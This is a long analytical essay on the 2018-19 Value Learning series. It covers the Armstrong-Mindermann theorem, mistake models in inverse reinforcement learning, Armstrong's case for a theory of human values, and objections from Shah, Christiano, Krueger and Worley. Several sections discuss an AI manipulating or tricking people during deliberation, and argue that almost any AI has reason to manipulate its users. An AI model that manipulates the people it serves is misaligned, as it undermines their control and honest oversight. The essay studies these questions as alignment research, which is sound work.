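# Objections to the 2018 retreat from ambitious value learning

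## What the 2018 essays argued and what they proposed instead

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that aims to build machines that work out what people want from data about them, so that programmers don't have to write the goal themselves. Hand-written goals have a poor record. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. If a video game score is that easy to get wrong, writing a goal for a system that plans cities looks risky, and learning the goal from people looks better.

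Between late 2018 and February 2019 the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, ran a series of essays called *Value Learning* on how far this idea can go. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, compiled it. For the first part he mostly reposted work by others and added linking notes. Paul Christiano of OpenAI and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each contributed an essay. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, contributed two, the second with Owain Evans, who had worked on inferring the preferences of people with biases. Shah told a reader at the outset that he planned to argue that learning a full human utility function was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

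### The older argument

Many people in the field saw ambitious value learning as the goal. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, a notice for a Cambridge reading group that covered the series, called it the "traditional" research agenda, and almost the only one open to somebody who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals.

The agenda's reasoning starts from the claim that people could not exploit a machine much more intelligent than they are, since it could find and close any weakness they could find. An agent that nobody can exploit must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which scores outcomes or whole histories of the world by how good they are. An agent whose choices fit no such function will accept a series of bets that is certain to leave it worse off. But a powerful system that maximises a slightly wrong function can produce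 a catastrophe, because hard optimisation favours the cases where the function differs from the real aim. Human values are complicated, so slight errors are easy to make. On this view, the utility function is the one thing the designers of a superintelligence control, and they have to get it right.

Ambitious value learning means learning, from data about humans, a utility function good enough for a far more capable AI to maximise in any situation. Narrow value learning does not require a full account of people's values. Shah defines it as learning to do what people want in a limited domain, while Christiano's slightly different definition is learning their instrumental goals (things they want as means to something else). Christiano drew the contrast between ambitious and narrow value learning in 2015 in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital. At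 the ambitious end, the AI could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want if humanity disappeared tomorrow. At the narrow end, it understands that its user is trying to schedule an appointment.

The usual technique for either purpose is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a learner observes somebody's behaviour and infers the reward function the person seems to be pursuing. Any such inference rests on a mistake model, an assumption about how the person's behaviour departs from what would best serve their preferences. A proposal can assume a mistake model without mentioning one. One reader of the series suggested that an AI first find out how people want their lives to go, and then infer their values only from lives of that kind. The reply was that this assumes anything people do may be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go.

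Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and corrigibility also come up throughout the debate. CEV is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer, which makes it one of the more ambitious proposals. A corrigible system lets the people it serves correct it, redirect it or shut it down.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

Shah tested ambitious value learning under favourable assumptions. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), he gave the learner unlimited computing power and any data, including how a person with false memories of their life so far would act in an arbitrarily complicated simulation. These assumptions remove many practical worries, such as an AI that acts on a half-learned utility function, or a function that fits the training data but fails when circumstances change. They leave what he called the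 specification problem, which is to define the behaviour we would want from the system, whether or not anyone could compute it in practice. Solving this problem would still fall well short of producing a safe machine, but if it has no solution even under these assumptions, engineers cannot fix it with more data.

Christiano had posed nearly the same problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which Shah reposted. Suppose a machine has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to produce a reasonable description of roughly what she wants. Christiano thought that researchers had made very little progress even on this "easy" version.

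The table shows everything she will do. An AI that copied it would act as she does, including her errors. To do better for her than she does for herself, the AI must discard some of her behaviour as error and treat the rest as evidence of what she wants, but the table doesn't show which is which. Only the mistake model separates the two, which is why Christiano called it "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

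Ordinary machine learning gives no help in choosing a mistake model, because engineers choose models by how well they predict, and two mistake models can predict the same behaviour equally well while classifying different parts of it as mistakes. The mistake models in use when Christiano wrote were crude. They added random noise to the observations, or treated people as choosing at random but favouring the better option. These models work for driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also did not count on cognitive science to solve the problem. A mature science of the mind might show that the question "what is the brain optimising?" was never well defined, and a principled answer would most likely be reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf.

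Christiano thought inferring goals from behaviour was a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because people could start building such systems immediately. But he objected that the approach assumed somebody could separate a person's real values from her imperfect pursuit of them, and that nobody had shown how to do this.

### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

In an October 2017 post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which Shah also reposted, Armstrong considered whether a machine could learn a person's mistakes and values together. He began with a toy agent that can press two buttons. It presses the first until an outsider presses a third button, X, and then it switches to the second; each further press of X makes it switch again. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case X overrides it. It might want to press the second, in which case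 X frees it to do so. Or it might always do what it wants, and X changes what that is. Armstrong's human parallels were coercive brain surgery, release from tiresome social obligations, and a change in what gives a person pleasure. Even an observer who knows everything about how the agent works has no reason to prefer one reading over the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved the point as a theorem. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner captures all of a person's intelligence, laziness and bias. An observer can at best learn π, so a pair (p, R) is a candidate explanation of the person whenever p(R) = π. The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such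 that p(R) = π. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They also use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does in this state of ignorance, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

A case with numbers shows what this amounts to. Suppose that a person picks cake over salad 70% of the time. A common mistake model in IRL is noisy (or Boltzmann) rationality, on which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options this gives

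P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more she values cake than salad, and β is how reliably she acts on her values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a large positive β she almost always chooses what she prefers. If P = 0.7, then βΔ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. The data determine only this product, not β or Δ separately.

| β | Δ | What she is like | What a helpful AI would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
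| 1 | 0.847 | Prefers cake, sometimes slips | Cake |
| 2 | 0.424 | Prefers cake by half as much, slips less for a given gap | Cake |
| −1 | −0.847 | Prefers salad, tends to choose against her own preference | Salad |

All three rows predict cake exactly 70% of the time. Observing ten thousand more lunches would make the 0.847 more precise, but it wouldn't help us tell which row is correct.

The first two rows differ only in scale, a long-known ambiguity in IRL. Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as harmless because doubling every value doesn't change the order of her preferences, though it would matter if the AI had to weigh her lunch against someone else's. The third row reverses the order, and watching her make other choices doesn't rule out that reversal. Suppose she also takes cake over fruit 60% of the time, so βΔ for that pair is 0.405. If β is the same in both cases, the gap between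 cake and fruit is about 48% of the gap between cake and salad, so we do learn something about her preferences. But if β is negative, both gaps change sign.

An obvious objection is that the third row is not a believable explanation. Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simple ones. Armstrong initially hoped that this would work here too. He and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an object, and asked whether this measure would favour the sensible explanation.

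A preference for short programs cannot reliably distinguish a person's values from their exact negative. Negating both halves of the sensible pair (p, R) gives (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. The signs cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer. This is the step from the first row of the table to the third.

Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the sensible one. One such explanation of the cake-eater is that she wants nothing and her planner consists only of her habits. Another is that she is perfectly rational and gets a point of reward at each moment for doing whatever she does, so on days when she eats salad, she wanted salad. Each is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to contain enough to generate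 the behaviour. An AI that believed the first explanation would find nothing to improve. One that believed the second would have no reason to change anything she does, which is Christiano's mimicry again.

A sensible explanation has to include more information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for something. Besides noting that the bias exists, a full account of a person must include how strong it is in each situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

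This last part of the case is weaker than the rest. They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They could not define "sensible" formally, and remark that a formal definition would probably have solved the problem already. The results also depend on the programming language used to measure length, and somebody could rig a language to give the sensible pair the shortest description. When Shah reposted Armstrong's post, he noted that the proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to regularisation, the penalties on complexity that machine learning engineers use in practice, though he found it suggestive. The trick with the two minus signs needs a reasonable language but no conjecture, and it is enough to show that data and simplicity together cannot identify the sensible pair.

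A further assumption about which rewards are plausible, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, could solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" without an added premise. People must add such premises constantly, because they judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. So the theorem leaves open whether the missing assumptions are many or few, and whether anyone can write them down. Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair", and Armstrong later told a commenter that he wanted to make IRL work and had a plan for getting round his own result.

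### False assumptions, and questions with no settled answer

Shah used Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* to explain why writing down the best available model of human bias and correcting it as failures appear is riskier than it sounds. Any such model will be incomplete, so the learner will be misspecified, meaning that some of its assumptions will be false. Machine learning is very good at predicting things it can check, such as the label on a photograph, but a person's values are a latent variable, a quantity inside the model that nobody observes. A misspecified model may therefore keep predicting well while its estimate of the person's values is wrong.

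In the cake example, suppose that she slightly prefers salad, with Δ = −0.4 and β = 1, but the cake is at eye level, which adds 1.247 to its pull. The total is 0.847, so she takes cake 70% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 and has no term for the cake's position will estimate that she prefers cake by 0.847. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.22 after 100 lunches to about 0.02 after 10,000, so the learner becomes ten times more confident in a preference she does not have. Its predictions will still be excellent as long as the cake stays at eye level. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about larger stakes when they warn, citing Milli and colleagues, that a misspecified model of human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

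*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Steinhardt and Evans, describes sources of false assumptions other than bias, including the problem of having only a short record of each person. A record of a student's afternoon at her desk looks much the same whether she loves the subject or dreads the exam. Shah observed that this problem would vanish if the learner had her entire policy. The shelf problem would remain, because her policy would show how she responds to shelves but not whether that response was a mistake.

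In the example so far, the learner has missed a fact about what she wants, but for many of the questions an ambitious learner must answer, there may be no such fact yet. Christiano pointed out in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* that people are unsure and inconsistent even about familiar questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. A utility function that works in any situation must also cover population ethics, unfamiliar kinds of creature and unforeseen technologies.

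Some evidence suggests that human judgement is unsettled even in cases far less exotic than these. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 experiments by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The two also cite studies which found that the order of survey questions affects the values people report. These results come from small laboratory tasks and questionnaires, so they do not show that people lack stable values about what matters most to them. But they make it hard to treat a person's judgement of her own rationality as a fixed starting point for inferring everything else.

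A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* raised a related problem with the series' generous assumptions. If different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, then an experimenter who gives her false memories and watches what she does is no longer studying her. Shah replied that he did not plan to tackle this, but that anyone who took the worry seriously had a reason to give up on the "true human utility function", and with it on any design in which an AI optimises one. He himself concluded that an AI needs continuing feedback from people to handle unfamiliar situations, because a function fixed in advance has to extrapolate and may do so in strange ways that nobody would have endorsed.

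### What the essays offered instead

If the older argument were sound, none of this would justify a retreat, because a superintelligence would have some utility function however hard it was to choose a good one. Shah therefore challenged the step from "nobody can exploit it" to "it maximises a utility function". He called the step empty rather than false, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One example is the function that gives the maximum score to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and zero to every other. The perfectly rational cake-eater had a reward function of this sort. The mathematics is therefore compatible both with a machine that takes over the world and with one that sits in a corner, so it can't be used to predict which of them people will build.

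His example was the pocket calculator. Describing it as an agent that wants to give correct answers predicts its behaviour well until somebody hits it with a hammer. After that, knowing how calculators work gives better predictions than any account of its goals.

Shah still thought that a system whose internal reasoning really maximised some simple utility function would raise all the classic concerns, and that people would likely build systems that try to pursue goals. But such systems would exist because people chose to build them, not because mathematics required it, and people could choose to build something else that did the same work.

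He listed several alternatives when he closed the series in February 2019. Designers could aim for corrigible agents, using "corrigible" to mean that an agent is trying to do what we want, which is looser than being willing to accept correction. They could have AI systems learn human norms and follow them while carrying out a task, much as a stranger can behave acceptably without knowing what everyone ultimately values. They could build many specialised services that keep one another in check, as in Eric Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services. Narrow value learners could serve as components of larger systems that speed up research or help people make decisions. Designers could also train the people who supervise an AI to give it better guidance, as other industries train the operators of complicated machinery.

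Two of the series' lessons apply to these proposals as much as to ambitious value learning. Shah argued that any system meant to produce good long-run outcomes must keep using data about humans to stay on course. He also held that any system that learns from human feedback makes some assumption about how to interpret it. A corrigible assistant that takes an instruction at face value therefore has a mistake model too, since it assumes the instruction contains no mistakes. The retreat reduces the problem of mistake models, because the assistant acts on a limited task and its users can object, but does not eliminate it.

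Christiano had considered in 2015 whether such modest learning could ever be enough. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* acknowledges that in the long run people will want AI systems to make plans far better than their own, and that a machine that only understands appointments and bug fixes seems unlikely to manage this. But he gave three reasons to think that the narrow approach can achieve more than it appears to.

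His first concerned instrumental goals. People want some very general things as means to other ends, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources, and understanding the world and their own wishes better. An AI could learn these goals and pursue them as ingeniously as it can. It would not be at a great disadvantage against less scrupulous competitors, and what it gained would stay under its users' control. The AI would need a robust grasp of an idea like "meaningful control", which is demanding, but it would not need to settle population ethics, and it could keep asking its users as conditions change.

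He also thought that narrow learning could guide deliberation. A person thinking through a hard question makes errors that she would recognise as errors by her own short-term standards, such as forgetting a consideration or losing track of her argument. An assistant that understood what she was trying to do at each step could help her avoid them without knowing what she should ultimately conclude. If she also had plenty of time, good advisers and good tools, her conclusions might serve as a definition of her values that nobody could have inferred from her behaviour at the start.

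The last reason Christiano gave was bootstrapping. People with capable assistants can form and carry out much more sophisticated plans than people without them. If each round of help with short-term goals leaves people better able to decide on the next, they may need no other help from the machine. Christiano offered these arguments as reasons for optimism and did not claim to have shown that the narrow approach is enough. He thought safety researchers had dismissed it too quickly and that the relation between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems was still poorly understood.

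Shah also hedged, more on some claims than on others. In introducing the series, he said he was confident that the obvious form of ambitious value learning faced major and perhaps insurmountable conceptual hurdles, though a different formulation, or some assumptions built in by hand, might get round them. He was even surer that the argument from exploitation was empty, and almost the only reason he gave for doubt was that other smart people found it important. He was more guarded about the strong claims in his closing essay as a whole. He asked readers to take them as his impressions, not his beliefs, and guessed that many researchers would disagree with them, or at least with their strength, for reasons he did not know.

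## The objection that the narrow approach postpones the hard problem

Christiano's defence of narrow value learning contains the main objection to it. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he conceded that perhaps nothing "short of the maximally ambitious approach" would solve the problem people ultimately care about. Once people want to use plans much better than their own, someone has to say what makes one of those plans better than another, and an assistant that has learned only its user's short-term goals can't help with that. Christiano also had the impression that most practitioners didn't consider the ambitious problem a research goal, even in the long term. If he was right, and narrow learning by itself doesn't lead to an answer, few people will be working on the question when an answer is needed.

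Armstrong thought that at least part of the work had to be done first. In December 2018, while the *Value Learning* series was still appearing, he published *Why we need a theory of human values*. In it, he criticizes any plan that relies on practical methods for finding out what people want, and narrow learners use the same methods.

### Armstrong's case for a theory of values

He sorted the methods into four families. The first infers preferences from behaviour by assuming that people are roughly rational. For example, Garry Kasparov played excellent chess against the computer Deep Blue, so he was presumably trying to win rather than trying to lose and failing. The second relies on what people say they value. The third treats regret, surprise and joy as signs of what people want. The fourth defines values as the output of an idealised procedure, such as CEV or Christiano's "indirect normativity",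 in which simulated people in ideal surroundings work out what is good. The argument has four premises.

1. In everyday life these methods roughly agree. A person who regrets a choice usually says that she regrets it, and avoids making it again.
2. A capable AI will take people out of everyday life, and they should want it to. A world without absolute poverty would be unlike anything humanity has known, and it is the kind of world we would want an AI to bring about.
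3. In unfamiliar conditions the methods will come apart, so that behaviour suggests one thing, statements another, and regret or an idealised procedure something else again.
4. An AI will then have to choose between the methods, and it should choose whichever best matches human values in the new conditions. To do that it needs a definition of human values.

To explain how measures that agree can later diverge, Armstrong described a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sunshine and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are different things, but anyone in this town who knows one can guess the rest, so people could treat them as interchangeable. The first rainstorm would show that they aren't. The four had agreed because the town's climate was limited, so it wouldn't help to ask which of them had been measuring "the weather" all along.

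A little arithmetic shows why more data from ordinary life would not prepare an AI for the rainstorm. Suppose it scores each situation as

score = w × (what she says) + (1 − w) × (how little she regrets it)

where each reading runs from 0 to 10 and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In everyday life both readings are 10 for good situations and 0 for bad ones, so the score is the same whatever w is. Now imagine a treatment that ends grief overnight. A widow says beforehand that she does not want to stop grieving for her husband, which gives a reading of 0. If she takes it anyway, she has no regrets the next morning, because it worked, and that reading is 10. The score is 10 × (1 − w), which can be anything from 0 to 10, and nothing she did before the treatment existed tells the AI what w should be.

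One reply is that sensible people know when each method fails. Armstrong agreed, and pointed out that the methods already fail in ordinary life if an AI applies them naively. For example, some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, people in courtrooms and political debates don't always state their true values, and people who pay to see horror films want to be frightened. People can learn to recognize such cases and disregard what the methods suggest.

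Armstrong did not think that engineers could build this kind of judgement into a machine one correction at a time. Nobody has a clear rule for when it is "the weekend", and an intuitive grasp of when people are being honest is far from a definition that somebody could program. People also disagree about the exceptions. Some economists deny that mental illness exists, while psychiatrists and most of the public are sure it does. Human judgement is inconsistent even about what counts as rational, as the Allais experiments suggested. Each correction also requires a further judgement about when to apply it, which soon needs corrections of its own. One could try to find the people with the best judgement, put them in the least biased conditions and automate whatever they decide, but Armstrong dismissed this as silly. It puts great effort into improving the judges without specifying what they should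 judge.

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a philosopher's version of the same regress. It lists as one problem of value learning that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay was less troubled by disagreement between the methods. The commenter argued that if each method fails in a different way, combining several should be safer than trusting any one of them, and that for most estimation questions they would bet on the average of fifty untrained people over a single excellent forecaster. The reply was that nobody can say what counts as a failure without some idea of what the methods are meant to measure. Averaging guesses works well when they scatter around a true figure, such as the weight of an ox. In the widow's case, the dispute is over whether a true figure exists, and an AI that averages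 the two readings is just setting w to one half.

Shah's objection was more damaging. He reviewed the essay in *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*, an issue of his research digest, the Alignment Newsletter. He strongly agreed that nobody should mix several methods into a fixed account of human preferences and then have a machine optimise it over the long term. But he suspected that the same criticism would apply to a theory of values, because people would construct it in today's conditions and it might not fit later ones. He added that this was hard to predict without seeing the theory.

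Armstrong can reply that a theory, unlike a bundle of correlations, offers principles for new cases. But people can only test those principles against their present intuitions about cases they can already imagine, so a theory could pass every available test and still fail in a situation nobody had imagined. Shah still preferred not to build a long-term optimiser at all.

### Assuming the problem away

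Researchers who want to work on other parts of AI safety can also assume that somebody else will define human values, and try to build a machine that follows the definition. Armstrong argued in *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* that this is harder than it sounds. He imagined researchers in 1933, just after the physicist Leó Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, asking whether they could build a bomb "assuming we've solved" chain reactions. If the assumption means that they have workable plans for a bomb, the answer is trivially yes. If it only means that some collection of matter will sustain a chain reaction, they still have nearly all the work to do.

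The post came out of a session at an AI safety meeting with the researcher David Krueger, who wanted to discuss how to test debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. He suggested that everyone assume the definition of human values was settled. The definition was roughly what people would answer if they could ponder a question for thousands of years. Armstrong pointed out that an AI might coerce or trick people while they pondered. If the definition does not exclude this, the debaters still have to solve the problem of trickery. If it does, the definition already solves much of the problem that debate was supposed to solve. In the extreme case, the definition is a finished computer program that resolves every contradiction in human values, and the only remaining question is whether the AI can run code.

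He recommended more exact assumptions. Researchers could suppose, for instance, that they have an algorithm that takes ten years to compute the verdict people would reach after debating for a thousand years. They could then ask separately whether anyone can approximate its output in a reasonable time, and whether that verdict is a good definition of values. Or they could assume only a few things that almost any account of human values would include, such as that the extinction of all intelligent life would be bad, and check whether debate leads there.

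Krueger replied that he had been asking about something else. Debate and similar schemes, which use AI helpers to inform human judgement, assume some trusted way of making decisions, such as one person thinking for as long as she likes. They aim to reach the same decisions much faster, perhaps in seconds where the person would need billions of years. Researchers can train a system on questions that the trusted process answers quickly, but they cannot check its answers to the slow ones and have to hope those are right too. Krueger therefore separated an idealised process that defines what we want from a method of approximating it. He wanted evidence about the approximation, and he thought the quality of the definition was mostly a separate matter.

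His concern was legitimate, and another commenter argued that approximation could fail however good the definition was. Philosophical thought might depend on brain processes that the thinker cannot observe or report, and a machine would then have no data from which to learn them. Krueger was not convinced, because the human in these schemes remains in charge and can ignore the helpers' advice.

But one of Krueger's own examples suggests that the two tasks are hard to keep apart. He imagined two copies of himself facing the same decision, one with AI helpers and one without. If they disagreed, he would trust the copy without helpers, because the helpers might have influenced the other in undesirable ways. A helper that points out a forgotten fact also influences the decision, though, and we would want it to. To say which copy better represents what Krueger wants, we need to know which influences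 are undesirable, and that is part of the definition.

Shah had made a similar distinction when he set out the specification problem in *What is ambitious value learning?*. Armstrong's complaint applies less to his version because he required a definition that would, in theory, let someone compute what the AI should do. A definition that mentioned "thousands of years of reflection" without saying who may interfere would not qualify. This requirement makes the distinction clear, but it leaves all the difficult material in the definition.

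### Whether an AI can avoid manipulating people without knowing their values

Armstrong accepted that the distinction was useful but said nobody could yet separate the two tasks completely. Krueger asked whether it was at least reasonable to assume that some tolerable definition of "manipulation" exists in principle. Armstrong answered in *How much can value learning be disentangled* that, contrary to his earlier view, there may be no definition that usefully separates the tasks.

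Christiano's first reason for optimism about the narrow approach was that an AI could learn the goal of leaving its users in meaningful control. A user whose assistant has talked her into every decision is not in meaningful control, so the assistant has to be able to identify manipulation. If it can't do that without a theory of her values, the narrow approach needs that theory too.

Armstrong first argued that almost any AI would have reason to manipulate people, because it will need them to do something. A friendly AI will also care about their states of mind, since it should prefer them happy. He then considered how a perfectly well-meaning and very intelligent adviser would explain something important. It would simplify, leave out details (some arguably relevant), stress whatever helped its listener understand and play down whatever might confuse her. A skilled manipulator does the same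 things. Honesty doesn't distinguish the two, because an adviser can steer people while telling them only the truth, or even the whole truth if it picks the order. The remaining difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But an AI rewarded for producing understanding is rewarded for producing particular states of mind, which looks a lot like the manipulation we were trying to rule out.

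Krueger thought this showed only that simple definitions fail. He had claimed that a good one might exist, and it is hard to prove that none does. He also thought better understanding was too weak a test, and gave an example with two slot machines. A gambler believes that the first pays 1 per play on average and the second pays 2. In fact they pay 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she plays the second. Then somebody shows her a long and accurate record of the second machine's payouts. She lowers her estimate for it to about 2/3 but still expects 1 from the first, so she switches to the first machine and loses 1/6 per play on average until experience corrects her. Her beliefs are more accurate than before, but if the informant did this on purpose, Krueger would call it manipulation.

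The example counts against one proposed definition, but it also suggests how a better one might work. We can say exactly how the informant harmed her, because we know she wants money. Outside a casino, the informant would have to know what else she wants.

Other commenters doubted that the problem was so deep. One reader asked whether Armstrong would consider teaching a form of manipulation, since teachers aim to improve their students' understanding and manage to measure it. He answered that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that we use part of our own values when we decide they are wrong. Greater understanding tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He liked these changes in values but could see why others would object.

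The same reader proposed defining good explanation instead of listing forbidden tricks, much as a secure computer system blocks everything its owner hasn't approved. For example, an AI might offer the facts most useful to the user, given her current beliefs and preferences. Krueger objected that this doesn't match what people mean by manipulation. Telling someone a true fact that only makes her sadder is of no use to her, but it isn't obviously manipulative. Armstrong thought "explanation" could be defined, but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could be.

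Armstrong held the same view of low-impact AI, which is designed to do its job while changing little else. Whatever such a system does, some utility function counts it as the worst thing that could have happened, so "little" has to mean little by standards that people care about. A commenter objected that by the same reasoning no AI could ever be friendly, and argued that a designer could measure impact against a wide range of simple goals, such as staying switched on or seeing as many blue pixels as possible, without describing human values at all. Armstrong replied that in his experience people need some of their values to decide which goals are reasonable to include.

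He did not claim that an AI needs a complete account of human values for this. He thought that designers could ban some extreme practices, and that an AI whose values were already close to ours would have less reason to manipulate us. When a reader suggested starting from an imprecise model of what people approve of and using it to restrict how the AI explains things and asks questions, he replied that such concepts depend partly on values but "don't need full human values to be defined". The narrow approach therefore needs less of a theory of values than *Why we need a theory of human values* seemed to require. But Christiano had said that learning about meaningful control would not require judgements on cases where human intuitions conflict, and the dispute over secular schooling is such a case.

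### Leaving the question to wiser people

If defining human values is so hard, we could leave it to people better equipped for the job. These might be our descendants, with capable assistants and more time, or the simulated people in Christiano's indirect normativity. The researcher Wei Dai raised this in a comment on Armstrong's essay. Armstrong had said that in extreme conditions none of the four methods would necessarily track any fundamental measure of human values. Dai could not see why this applied to indirect normativity, where a group of people in an ideal environment would be doing their best to find that measure, and asked how we could expect to do better if their answer was no good.

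Armstrong replied that we can already describe ways such a procedure could fail. Social pressures inside the group might go wrong, or its members might become twisted in ways nobody foresaw. He argued that since we can see that the procedure's output might be wrong, we cannot use it as our definition of human values. With a better understanding of values, we could automate the check for such failures and include it in the definition.

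But another commenter pointed out that the simulated people can describe these failures too. They would have every reason to develop a theory of what might go wrong, isolate parts of their project and inspect them from outside. If noticing a flaw while the procedure is running is enough to fix it, then they will have dealt with any flaw we foresee now.

Armstrong called this an "almost fully general counterargument", since it would let us put off nearly any problem. He had thought of some of the worries himself and did not trust idealised versions of other people to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. He didn't consider himself special, so other people would presumably think of problems he had missed, which was a reason to include many different people in the simulation. But a larger group brings more risk from social dynamics, and somebody would have to design it carefully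 beforehand. Wiser successors were useful, he said, but somebody still has to decide who they are, how to set up their deliberation and what question to ask them.

Armstrong correctly identifies a gap in the commenter's argument, which covers only flaws that people inside the procedure can notice and still want to correct. If the procedure gradually changes what its members care about, they may notice the change and approve of it. The widow is in this position the morning after her treatment, when she knows that it ended her grief and does not want the grief back.

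A commenter also asked why the present is a better time to decide. If we are better placed than our successors, the reason matters more than any answer we might reach now. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now much better than those that would act on simulated versions of ourselves, and that we agree with our present values more than with whatever values those versions might come to hold. He concluded that we should work on problems about values early and leave the technical problems to the simulated successors.

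The first reason is plausible for simulated people in strange surroundings but weaker for our own descendants, who would know their circumstances at least as well as we know ours. The second is true almost by definition, but it supports deciding early only if we would rather keep our present values than find out what we would think after more reflection. Many people who hope for wiser successors want the opposite. Someone who expects reflection to improve her values will not mind if her later self disagrees with her, as long as the disagreement comes from reflection rather than manipulation or drift. To tell these apart, we need some account of what counts as improvement. Armstrong can fairly say that this account is part of the theory he was asking for, though only a small part.

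Another commenter read the essay as claiming that we are doomed unless we fully specify the correct theory of human values. The commenter thought it might be enough to give the simulated people a critical set of considerations and let them work out the rest. Armstrong agreed, adding only that a theory of values was a direct way of getting some of those considerations.

### Which premises each side needs

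The narrow approach relies at least as much as Armstrong does on the premise that the methods agree in everyday life. A scheduling assistant doesn't need a theory of values because what its user says, does and regrets all indicate the same time for an appointment.

Capable AI would almost certainly also take people into unfamiliar conditions, but the argument depends on how this happens. If change comes in small steps, and people can object after each one, an AI never has to score a world that nobody has seen. Christiano expected systems to keep collecting data and asking their users questions as circumstances changed. Armstrong addressed this only in a parenthesis, where he said that human feedback was not generally an option for choosing between the methods. The essay on disentangling gives a reason, which is that a system that decides how and when to ask can influence the answer. The widow,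 for example, would answer differently before and after the treatment. Armstrong's four premises are therefore not enough against a gradual version of the narrow approach. He also needs his claim about manipulation, which he held only in a moderate form.

His claim that the methods diverge is a prediction, which he supported with an analogy and a few examples. In the philosophical paper *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is more hopeful that an AI could predict the many values people never show in their behaviour. The paper argues that our values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others, so an AI could infer values from other values as well as from what people do. If that is right, unfamiliar cases may be less open than the weather analogy suggests. But the AI would have to start from something, and in the widow's case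 that would be either her wish to grieve or her contentment afterwards.

The remaining premise is that an AI must have a definition of human values in order to choose. Shah rejected it most clearly in March 2020, in a discussion under Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020). Worley argues that we need to understand human values to build an aligned AI, that we are confused about them, and that we could not check the answer if an AI found it for us. Shah agreed that we are confused, but wrote that he and his friends were all confused about human values and his friends were still more or less aligned with him. If AI systems were like his friends but superintelligent, that sounded broadly fine to him. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the aim should be a trustworthy process for learning values, even if we could not verify the structure it found.

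Worley answered that friendship works because friends are not very powerful. He expected that a superintelligence only as well aligned as a friend would optimise so hard that small differences between its aims and ours would become large. Shah asked whether it would be bad for the world if a friend became ten times more intelligent. Worley thought it would, and cited rulers whose power had magnified their mistakes. His examples included Stalin's collectivisation of farms and Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan, both of which he took to be well intentioned.

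These examples are weak evidence. Worley himself noted that dictators gain power without gaining foresight, while a more intelligent friend would gain both, and Shah had already said that he would probably doubt the good intentions. Shah conceded that a well-meaning superintelligence could make mistakes but thought they were unlikely to be catastrophic for humanity. His analogy is also weak in one respect, since he trusts his friends partly because he knows how people work in general. For an AI he would need a substitute, such as knowing what its training rewards and having tested it while it was still simple enough to understand.

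Neither persuaded the other, but they mostly agreed on what to do first. Worley thought it quite reasonable to start with extensions of narrow value learning, since they are easier to build. But he expected them to fail, and wanted somebody to have studied the alternative before they did.

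## The objection that good long-term outcomes need idealised values

When Shah told Worley that a superintelligence as well aligned as his friends sounded broadly fine, he assumed that the people it helped would remain good judges of the help. Wei Dai thought many AI safety plans implicitly relied on this assumption, and that it was probably false. In his view, people's values make sense only in conditions fairly close to those they are used to, so an AI that faithfully served its users' present wishes could soon take them into very different conditions and corrupt those values.

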